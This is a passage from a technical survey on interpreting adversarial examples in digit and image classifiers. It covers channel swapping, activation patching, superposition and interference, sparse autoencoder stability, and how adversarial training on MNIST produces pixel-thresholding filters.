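where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations and eᵢ picks out unit i. Then they replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which amounts to adding up all the units with random weights. Both searches gave rows of similar-looking digits. They described one unit as sensitive to a "lower round stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to a "lower left loop". They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the meaning seems to lie in the space of activations as a whole.

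They made this comparison by eye, on a handful of rows, and the result may reflect the method more than the units. If activations cluster by class, the images farthest along almost any direction will come from one or two classes and will look alike. The row for the "lower left loop" direction consists of 2s, which also share a curved top and a base stroke, so several other labels would fit it equally well. Even if the network had a real loop detector, its row of images would look no more convincing than a random direction's.

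Calling a unit a loop detector requires more evidence than a row of images that strongly activate it. The unit should respond to the loops of 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s alike, respond less when a clear gap opens the loop, and ignore faint haze. Random directions in the same layer should do worse on the same images. The classifier's decision must also depend on the unit. Random directions can be especially misleading here because the logits depend on the last hidden layer only through ten weighted sums, so a direction can be strongly activated by similar-looking images and still have little effect on any decision.

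### Swapping channels between a clean and an attacked run

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested dependence directly in convolutional networks. They swapped whole feature maps, which they call channels. If h holds the first layer's output for a clean image and h′ its output for the attacked version, the mixed layer is

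h_mixed = m · h + (1 − m) · h′,

where m is 0 for the chosen channels and 1 for the rest. The remaining layers then run as usual on this mixture. Coppola and Lee used only test images that the network classified correctly when clean, and they measured both the fall in accuracy and the Euclidean length of the change in the logits.

The simplest task was to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. The network had four convolutional layers, with 16 channels in the first, and reached 98.92% accuracy on clean test images. A strong version of PGD with a budget of 0.30 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Swapping in a single channel from the attacked run had no major effect. Serious errors appeared only when almost half the channels came from that run, and some sets of seven cut accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Accuracy was then below 30%, while random guessing would give 50%, so those sets of channels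 push the network towards the wrong digit rather than just making its output random.

The CIFAR-10 network also had 16 channels in its first layer, but attacking a single channel could lower its accuracy by up to 19 points, and attacking one particular set of three lowered it by 98. Attacking most other sets of three had little effect.

Coppola and Lee suggest that the MNIST network withstands single swaps because the data are simple and the learned features are redundant. A search that tests one unit at a time can miss redundant features. If three copies, each with a third of the weight, replace the top unit in the worked example, restoring one copy raises the lead only from −1.2 to −0.2. No single unit then appears responsible, although restoring all three still flips the answer.

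They also found that channels with larger kernel weights tend to be more vulnerable, and suggest that large weights amplify the perturbation. The correlation doesn't prove this, because wea channel's weights can grow without making it more vulnerable. If each unit outputs the larger of zero and its input, doubling a channel's weights and bias while halving the next layer's weights on that channel leaves the network's output the same for every input, and the channel exactly as vulnerable as before.

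A mixed layer may also be a state that no image could produce, since some channels' activations come from a clean digit and the others' from an attacked one. This mismatch could cause part of the damage. The experiment ranks channels but doesn't determine what they respond to, so the seven harmful channels might detect strokes, haze or both.

### Restoring clean activations in attacked photographs

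Coppola and Lee put attacked activations into a clean run, which shows which channels are enough to cause an error. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, did the reverse with 256 ImageNet photographs and GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network. They restored one filter at a time to its clean activation and measured

patch effect = (patched lead − attacked lead) / (clean lead − attacked lead),

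where the lead is the logit of the original class minus that of the attacker's target. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect. In the three-unit example, the top unit scores 3.0 / 3.2, or 0.94, and the stem unit −0.09.

In GoogLeNet, the best single filter for an image typically scored about 0.20 more than the average filter. Across the 256 images, 184 different filters came out best. Even when the photograph stayed the same and only the attacker's target varied, 54 different filters came out best. Searching for small groups of connected filters raised the average effect only to 0.26.

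Of the 256 best filters, 254 were in later layers, meaning layer 32 or beyond in Rathi and Yu's numbering of the network's convolutions. They infer that the attacks exploit later layers and that the network processes clean and attacked images similarly early on. This doesn't follow, because restoring every activation in the first layer would make all later layers run as they do on the clean image, which would undo the attack completely. The attack's effect passes through the early layers too, but there it may be spread over so many filters that restoring one achieves little. The 3-against-7 network shows how this can happen, because its first-layer changes together were enough to ruin the answer, but the change in any single channel was not.

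### A network with a secret labelling rule

Neither experiment showed what the influential units compute. In 2023, Stephen Casper set a challenge to work this out. He released a convolutional network that sorted MNIST images into two classes by a secret rule. Solvers had the images but not the labels, and one clue, an image of a 1. They also knew that the rule was simple and that the network's test accuracy was 95.58%.

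With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the logits, which corresponds to a single direction in the last hidden layer of 200 units, set by the final weights. A plot of each image's activations in the two dimensions that captured most of the variation formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along both arms. Generating the input that most excites each unit helped explain the arms. The units that mattered fell into two groups, one showing a 1 and the other the negative of a 1. The clue image lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative, made by subtracting each pixel value from 1, fitted the other arm.

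This suggested a rule that subtracts 0.5 from every pixel of the clue image, multiplies the result by the test image pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The rule assigns images with a middling total to one class and images with a very high or very low total to the other. It matched the network's answers 96.2% of the time.

The solvers then tried to disprove their explanation by switching units off. They first set units to zero, but the resting contribution of the "negative 1" units was below zero, and removing it pushed almost every image into the same class. When they instead set each unit to its lowest value over the dataset, the results matched the explanation. Switching off the "1" units reduced performance to chance on images resembling the clue and hardly affected images resembling its negative. Switching off the "negative 1" units did the opposite.

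The strictest test replaced the activations of all 200 units at once. According to the explanation, 48 units belong to the "1" group, 31 belong to the "negative 1" group, and the other 121 have no role. Each unit in the two groups received its activation from another image for which the explanation predicted a similar value, while the other 121 received theirs from any image. Between 93% and 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

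This is much stronger evidence than a row of similar images, because the explanation predicted in advance which replacements would be harmless. But all the tests used ordinary MNIST images, whereas an attacker looks for rare inputs on which a network behaves unusually. An explanation that fits 94% of ordinary images could leave out the responses that an attack exploits.

### Reading digit patterns from the weights

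Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, make the detective work easier by changing the network. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, with no further non-linear function. Without biases, each logit is then a sum over pairs of inputs, xᵀQx, where the matrix Q comes directly from the weights. Q can always be put in symmetric form without changing the result, and a symmetric matrix splits into eigenvectors vᵢ, patterns at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues λᵢ:

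logit = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

Each pattern adds to the logit or subtracts from it, depending on the sign of its eigenvalue. A unit that multiplies the ink at two pixels, for example, computes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The pattern "both inked" counts in favour and "one inked, the other blank" counts against. If both pixels are fully inked, the result is 1, and if only one is, the two terms cancel. This rewriting describes the unit exactly, whereas a gradient describes it only near one image.

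On MNIST, the strongest patterns look like pieces of digits. For class 5, the two largest positive patterns respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The first negative pattern for class 4 marks ink that would most likely turn a 4 into a 9, as expected of a network that uses closure. The top patterns are fairly reproducible, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 across networks trained from different starting points. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Unlike Szegedy and colleagues' random directions, these patterns come from the calculation that produces the logits.

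The formula can also account for individual answers. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network still got it right because the negative patterns suppressed 6 and 8 much more than 5, which a list of the features the digit matched would not show.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on Casper's task. They found one large positive eigenvalue whose pattern was the target image, without using the dataset or the clue. But they had to train a new network because the method doesn't work on the original one. The earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) identifies this change of architecture as the method's main drawback. In deeper networks, the method also needs meaningful output directions from another source, and each pattern may not have a single meaning.

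To test whether the patterns control the answer, Pearce and colleagues built adversarial masks from the weights, without running the network. A mask mᵢ is a fixed image that they add to every digit. They chose it to match one pattern in a set of ten and none of the others, so that vᵢ · mᵢ = 1 and vⱼ · mᵢ = 0 for every other pattern vⱼ. Even though the network had trained on noisy images, a mask aimed at class 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and it made the network classify more digits as 3s.

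The masks confirm that the patterns affect the decision. A smooth mask unrelated to the patterns would have been a stricter comparison than a shuffled one, because shuffling keeps the pixel values but destroys any smoothness. The pattern behind the mask looks like a 3 but the mask does not, so an input that doesn't resemble a digit can set off a response whose picture looks like one. The picture shows the ideal input, while the stability test concerns all the other inputs that excite the response.

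Networks trained without added noise learned patterns that put weight on outlying pixels near the edge of the image, and a mask confined to edge pixels that fewer than 1% of images use could still mislead them. These are the conditions that Tanay and Griffin describe for a tilted boundary. In this case, the problem was visible in the weights before anyone ran an attack.

### When the extracted features change

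Many networks have units that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers usually attribute to superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these responses by expressing a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then name the patterns and check which ones are active. The evidence on how stable these patterns are comes from language models, not digit classifiers.

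Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that small changes to the input can replace the active features and so change the interpretation. They swapped one word of a sentence for a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the average score was 0.37, meaning about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list. For the autoencoder of a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.78, or about 17 or 18 features.

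A perturbation may change the language model's own computation, in which case a faithful list of features should change too. Ladner and Althoff accept this, and report that one-word synonym changes altered the model's prediction of the next word 21% of the time. They also retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder to follow the model more closely under perturbation. Even then, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features, which they attribute to the model's own fragility.

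A change in a sparse autoencoder's features may not always reflect a change in the model's computation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for the most damaging replacement of a single token (a word or part of one), which reduced the overlap with the original features to roughly 20–30%. They then trained linear probes on the language model's own activations to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks raised the share of cases that the probes missed by at most 4.5 percentage points, and often not at all. So the property could still be detected in the activations after most of the autoencoder's features had changed. However, a probe for one broad property can't show that the rest of the computation stayed the same, so part of the change in features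 may still have reflected a real change in the computation.

A successful adversarial attack has certainly changed the network's computation, so if the autoencoder's "closed top" feature switches on when a perturbed 4 is classified as a 9, it may correctly reflect the network's mistake. A better test of the autoencoder would use perturbations that barely change the layer's activations or the logits. If the list of features still changes, the extraction is at fault. If the activations change substantially and patching them changes the margin, the network has responded to the perturbation, and the new features may describe that response accurately.

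## Interference between features that share the same units

A layer of 20 hidden units can represent more than 20 features if each feature is a pattern of activity across several units. This is called superposition, and it can cause interference. When two patterns overlap, the presence of one feature changes the value that later layers compute for the other. Some researchers think interference explains much of what adversarial perturbations do. If they are right, a digit network could misclassify an image even when every detector responds correctly to the ink.

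### How one feature leaks into another

Suppose a layer represents M features. Feature i has a direction vᵢ, which is a list of numbers with one entry per unit and a Euclidean length of 1, and a strength aᵢ that depends on the image. The layer's activations are the sum

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

A later layer reads feature j by multiplying h with vⱼ. Since vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), where the sum runs over every feature i other than j.

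The first term is the feature's own activation and the sum is the interference. If all the directions are at right angles, every product in the sum is zero and the read-out is exact. But a layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles, so if it represents more features, some must overlap. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one image and so few terms in the sum are nonzero. A negative bias followed by a cut-off at zero can also remove small amounts of interference. Neither effect helps much against an input chosen to activate many overlapping features at once.

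For example, a layer with only two units could represent the digits 3, 0 and 5 by the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The directions for 3 and 0 are at right angles, and the direction for 5 lies halfway between them, overlapping each by 0.71.

| Input | Evidence for 3, 0, 5 | Score for 3 | Score for 0 | Score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 3 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Weak 3 and weak 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
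| Clear 3 with a little 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Two pieces of weak evidence give class 5 the highest score, although the input contains no evidence for a 5. The last row more closely resembles an attack. The evidence for a 3 is twice as strong as the evidence for a 0, yet the network classifies the input as a 5. Only 0.34 of evidence for a 0 would have been enough to produce this result. Getting the same result by adding evidence for a 5 would take 0.8, as much as the input has for a 3.

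### The most damaging perturbation

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect on artificial data. Each input has a group of numbers for every class, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. An encoder matrix W compresses the input x to m numbers, h = Wx, and the score of class c is w_c · h, where w_c is that class's read-out direction. When there are more than m classes, these directions must overlap. Unlike with handwritten digits, a program can recompute the correct class after any perturbation. An attack counts as a success only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct class.

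Suppose an attacker wants class t to overtake the source class s, using a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε. The best choice is

δ = ε g / ‖g‖, where g = Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The proof is short:

1. The perturbation changes h by Wδ, so it changes t's lead over s by (w_t − w_s) · Wδ, which equals g · δ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖ ‖δ‖, and therefore at most ε‖g‖.
3. The perturbation reaches that limit when it points along g and has length ε.

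In the three-digit example, when encoding and read-out use the same directions, turning a 3 into a 5 gives g the entries −0.29 for evidence of a 3, +0.29 for a 5 and +0.71 for a 0. The largest change is to the evidence for a 0, which is neither the source nor the target. A perturbation of length 0.29 is enough to change the classification of the clear 3. With a third unit and all three directions at right angles, the entry for 0 would vanish and the perturbation would need a length of 0.57. The evidence for a 3 and for a 5 would then both be 0.4, so any further change in the same direction would turn the input into a real 5.

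Stevinson and colleagues compared the directions this formula gives with the perturbations PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about 0. An independent replication in 2026 got 1.00 in all three cases. The replicators think their figures are higher because they let PGD keep improving the perturbation, while the original experiment stopped it as soon as the classifier's answer changed.

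The match is weaker evidence for interference than it looks. Because both layers are linear, the formula is the same as the linear account's best attack under a limit on Euclidean length, and PGD should find that attack whether or not the directions overlap. The replication supports this, since PGD still followed the formula when there were as many dimensions as classes, even though the attacks failed. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. When the replicators kept only the random perturbations that succeeded, similarity to the formula rose to 0.64 for six classes and 0.21 for 90.

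### What happens as compression rises

Varying the amount of compression is a better test. The table shows the percentage of inputs that networks still classified correctly when the attack could perturb each input by a length of up to 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
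| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Accuracy falls steeply in every column, and the replicators can explain most of the differences. With two dimensions, they trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which made the networks more robust. With five dimensions, they used a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes this attack, but its released code omits it, so the original five-dimension figures probably overstate robustness.

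The replication did not support a secondary claim by Stevinson and colleagues, that a wider bottleneck is more robust at the same ratio of classes to dimensions. The wider bottleneck was less robust at a ratio of two, about equally robust at three, and more robust only at four.

More classes per dimension also means more classes in total, which gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim at. This is a possible confound, but the table suggests that it isn't the main reason for the fall in accuracy. Eight classes in two dimensions left 11.1% of answers correct, while ten classes in five dimensions left 87.2%. In the replication, the figures were 18.7% and 70.5%.

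The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If the 5 in the earlier example pointed along (0.71, −0.71), the layer would have the same number of directions, but the best attack for turning a 3 into a 0 would also remove evidence for a 5. In the original arrangement, that attack would not change the evidence for a 5.

This may explain why attacks transfer between networks. The best perturbation depends only on the overlaps between directions, and rotating the whole arrangement leaves those overlaps unchanged. Two networks with rotated copies of one arrangement therefore have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to appear together,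 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

The replication found the same order, but its rates differed in the paired and ring settings, where it used different parameters. It also found that when dimensions are scarce, features that often occur together can merge into almost the same direction. Stevinson and colleagues had expected such features to move apart, which would avoid interference.

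Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to non-robust features that the networks learn from similar data. In the independent setting, every network had to use the same class evidence, but attacks still rarely transferred. At least in these small networks, learning the same features isn't enough for attacks to transfer.

### A 3 and a 0 that come out as a 5

The directions in the three-digit example are not arbitrary. Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, found a similar arrangement in a network trained on MNIST. Their network has 128 hidden units that take the pixels directly as input, followed by two branches:

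- The uncompressed branch passes the 128 activations straight to the output layer.
- The compressed branch first squeezes them into two numbers, then expands these back into 128 activations and passes them to the same output layer.

They trained both branches together, with a penalty that kept most units silent on any one image. On ordinary digits, the uncompressed branch reached 95.81% test accuracy. The branch compressed to two numbers reached 94.34%, only about 1.5 points lower.

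Nearly 40 of the 128 units were in use, and most responded mainly to one digit. Exceptions included a unit for a loop in the upper part of the image, which was strongly active for both 4s and 9s. In the two-dimensional space, the directions of the units for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0.

Wilkinson and Anley then drew an image by hand that combined a 3 and a 0, using only black and white pixels. Only three units responded, two detectors for 3 and one for 0, which correctly matched the image. The uncompressed branch gave class 3 a positive score. In the compressed branch, the same three activations added up to a point in the direction of the 5s, so the expansion activated four previously inactive units for 5, and the branch classified the image as a 5.

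The mistake here happened entirely in the read-out. The network's detectors for 5 had not responded to the image, but a saliency map or a list of active units taken after the compression would suggest that the network had found parts of a 5. By contrast, the unit that adds up grey at the top of a 4 does respond to a smudge, which raises aⱼ in the read-out formula, whereas here the mixture raises the sum.

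The example is limited evidence about adversarial perturbations. The drawing isn't a small change to a digit, and it isn't clear that readers would agree on which digit it shows. The compression is also extreme, since fitting ten classes into two dimensions means five classes per dimension, which is beyond the worst case in the table above. Wilkinson and Anley don't claim to explain ordinary perturbations. But their example does show that overlapping directions can produce a wrong digit even when the detectors are correct, in a network trained on real handwriting.

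### The case for superposition as the main cause

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the primary one. Their first experiments used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when the features are zero more often, so changing how often they are zero changes the amount of superposition.

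Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. This is probably because an active feature gives its opposite a negative read-out, which the cut-off at zero removes. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training the networks on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. This reduced superposition, and in the one pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

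For larger networks, they used versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet photographs with different degrees of adversarial training. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations and found that, with the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But adversarial training might instead make the activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if features overlapped just as much.

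Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the network's last stage. Clean photographs activated 126 on average, and those perturbed with PGD activated 351. This fits the idea that an attack works by switching on many interfering features, although FGSM raised the count only to 128. The increase could also be a consequence of the attack rather than its mechanism, since a network in an unusual state may need more dictionary features to describe it. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

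Gorton and Lewis's theory could also explain the relabelling experiment, in which networks trained on perturbed images with wrong labels learned to classify ordinary photographs. They suggest that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features. In the three-digit example, the perturbation that turns a 3 into a 5 contains some evidence for a 5, so a new network could learn something true about 5s from it. But it contains more than twice as much evidence for a 0, so the network could also learn to label 0s as 5s. Gorton and Lewis didn't test this explanation.

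### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If interference is the main weakness, training against perturbations should reduce it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that this happens because the network drops non-robust features, leaving fewer to share the hidden units. Elimadi tested this in the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, designating 30 features as robust and 70 as non-robust in advance. The robust features were multiplied by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity, adversarial training dropped all 70 non-robust features and only those. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

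The set-up makes this result almost unavoidable. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value close to 6, so the input typically has a length of about 10. The attack can change the input by up to a tenth of the average length, or about 1. That is five times the largest value a weak feature can have, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature, and the network loses little by ignoring them. The task also has no classes, so "non-robust" here means only "faint". In the account by Ilyas and colleagues, a non-robust feature has to predict the label. Elimadi describes his version as an approximation.

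Results on MNIST are less tidy. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a layer effectively uses. They fitted a sparse autoencoder, calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and computed

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer measures superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer carries more features than it can keep separate.

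Adversarial training against PGD, with perturbation budgets of up to 0.3 per pixel, raised the number of effective features on two-class tasks, sometimes doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it lowered the number by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network width. Among networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, those with eight hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained features even with all ten digits.

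This contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, but it fits the smaller experiments, where 100 features share 20 units and some have to be dropped. It doesn't show that interference gets worse as wide networks become robust, because a layer with 512 units could go from 50 effective features to 100 and still keep them all at right angles. F also doesn't measure how the directions are arranged, which Stevinson and colleagues showed to matter.

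### How much an ordinary digit network has

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s shows that it is not necessary for digits, because that model has no hidden features to superpose and FGSM still fooled it almost every time. The theory is about how a network compresses what it has learned, so it does not cover the overlap between strokes in the images themselves, which arises because there are far more possible strokes than pixels.

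In most digit networks, the final layer isn't crowded. Ten classes need only ten dimensions for their directions to be at right angles, and even the simple textbook network with 15 hidden units has more, so the class directions don't have to interfere as they do in a two-dimensional bottleneck. But a network may use fewer dimensions than it has. When Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on CIFAR-10 with a stronger penalty on large weights, its 384-dimensional final representation shrank until six dimensions held 95% of the variation. Attacks then followed the overlaps between classes much more closely.

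Stevinson and colleagues used the same kind of network to test directly how much crowding in the final layer matters when there are ten classes. They inserted bottlenecks of different widths and attacked with a budget of 2/255 per pixel.

| CIFAR-10 network | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.6% | 89.1% |
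| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack hardly depends on the width of the bottleneck, and conclude that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. But the same figures are equally strong evidence against interference between classes as the main cause. Removing four-fifths of the overlap left the network almost as easy to fool, and it kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack (15% compared with 20%). The overlaps do help to predict which other classes' scores an attack will change. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 in the two-dimensional network and 0.16 in the ten-dimensional one.

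That leaves the earlier layers, which may represent many more strokes, gaps and edges than they have units. Bereska and colleagues warn that absolute feature counts depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so their method is better at comparing digit networks than at measuring how many features any one of them represents. The read-out formula could be used to measure interference more directly. When a perturbation raises a network's closed-top reading on an open 4, one could work out how much of the increase comes from the closed-top feature's own activation and how much from other features that overlap with it. If most of it comes from the feature's own activation, the detector is responding to faint grey ink, and giving the feature its own direction would not help.

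## What digit classifiers learn when trained against perturbations

If a detector responds to faint grey ink, adversarial training tries to correct this by showing the network such ink during training and correcting its wrong answers. This training also tends to make gradient maps sparser and reduces superposition in some networks, but neither effect shows that the network has learned strokes and loops. In the best-known MNIST example, much of the robustness seems to come from something simpler than learning these shapes.

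### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those that change no pixel by more than 0.3. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. One training step on MNIST goes as follows:

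1. Take a batch of labelled digits and hold the network's weights fixed.
2. Attack each digit with PGD, using a random start within 0.3 of the original and 40 steps of size 0.01.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed digits, keeping their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

The next step needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Step 4 treats the perturbed digits as fixed, even though they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily.

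Training against a weak attack may not protect a network from a stronger one. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD can also fail if the network is too small, and some small networks that could learn ordinary digits gave every image the same class after this training.

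### The 2017 result

The main MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. After adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 95.6% under FGSM. PGD with 40 steps lowered its accuracy to 93.2%, and 100 steps with 20 random starts lowered it to 89.3%. The small convolutional network that Hummel and colleagues attacked at the same budget had an accuracy of 0.41%.

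The robustness depends closely on the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues report a sharp drop in accuracy shortly above 0.3. They also note that no classifier can withstand a budget above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Paiton and colleagues provide more recent figures for a limit on Euclidean length. A change of length 2 toward the nearest decision boundary ruined the accuracy of their ordinary MNIST network but left an adversarially trained one with 68.99% accuracy. At length 4, the trained network's accuracy was 0.59%. Their search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so a better attack might lower the 68.99%. The 0.59% is hard to call a failure, since closing the top of a handwritten 4 to make it look like a 9 takes a change shorter than length 4.

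### Three filters that act as thresholds

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their network and found that it used only three of its 32 first-layer filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it didn't compare neighbouring pixels at all. It computed

max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel value x, with learned constants α and β. The output is zero until the pixel is darker than β/α, and then it rises. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same kind of filters.

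The total ink at the top of a 4 or 9 shows why training would favour thresholds. In the earlier example, that region has 30 pixels, with two pixels' worth of ink in an open 4 and ten in a 9. If every pixel is either blank or full, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can add grey to the 28 blank pixels of the 4 and fade the ten full pixels of the 9.

| Image | Sum of ink | Sum after a threshold at 0.5 |
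|---|---|---|
| Clean 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacked 4 | 2 + 28 × 0.3 = 10.4 | 2 |
| Clean 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacked 9 | 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7 | 10 |

No cut-off on the plain sum works, because the attacked 4 has more ink than either 9. With the threshold, every blank pixel ends up at 0.3 at most and counts as 0, while every full pixel stays at 0.7 or above and counts as 1. The threshold cancels any change below 0.5 to a pixel that is exactly black or white. Smaller changes can flip pixels in between, with 0.45 being enough for a nearly blank pixel at 0.05 and 0.1 for a grey edge pixel at 0.4.

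A single learned filter protects only blank pixels, because its output still falls when a full pixel fades. Two filters together can protect both blank and full pixels. For example, max(0, 5x − 2) − max(0, 5x − 3) is 0 for every pixel value up to 0.4 and 1 for every value from 0.6 upwards. Mądry and colleagues describe the first layer as three copies of the image thresholded at different values. Later layers could combine these copies into such a step, but the inspection doesn't show that they do.

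Thresholding requires no knowledge of digits. On a purely black-and-white image, the layers after the threshold receive exactly the same input before and after the attack, so their output can't change. This would be true even if they had learned random labels or distinguished 4s from 9s by the low foot of the stem. The threshold does fix one fault, since thirty faint pixels can no longer have the combined effect of a stroke. But it leaves every other spurious cue in place, and it could also hide a faint but real change in which digit the image shows.

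The evidence on how much robustness thresholds alone can provide is mixed. Mądry and colleagues built the modifications they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, had more success by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before giving it to an ordinary convolutional network, during both training and testing. Accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was 64%, compared with 0% without rounding and 88% for the adversarially trained network. Thresholding therefore seems to account for a large part, but not all, of the gain from adversarial training on MNIST.

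### The same network under three norms

Schott and colleagues attacked six classifiers with a wide range of methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives the median size of that perturbation, then the accuracy when perturbations are limited to 0.3 for the largest pixel change, 1.5 for Euclidean length, or 12 for the number of pixels changed. ABS (analysis by synthesis) is their own classifier, and its binary version first rounds each pixel to black or white.

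| Classifier | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Convolutional with rounding | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.19 / 22% | 1.5 / 53% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry) | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 0.23 / 8% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

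The adversarially trained network was the easiest of the six to fool when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. Changing four pixels was typically enough, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The training budget of 0.3 was too small to turn a blank pixel fully black, and a threshold does not block such a change. The second layer's weights also covered a much wider range than in the ordinary network, which may have increased the effect of each pixel that crossed a threshold.

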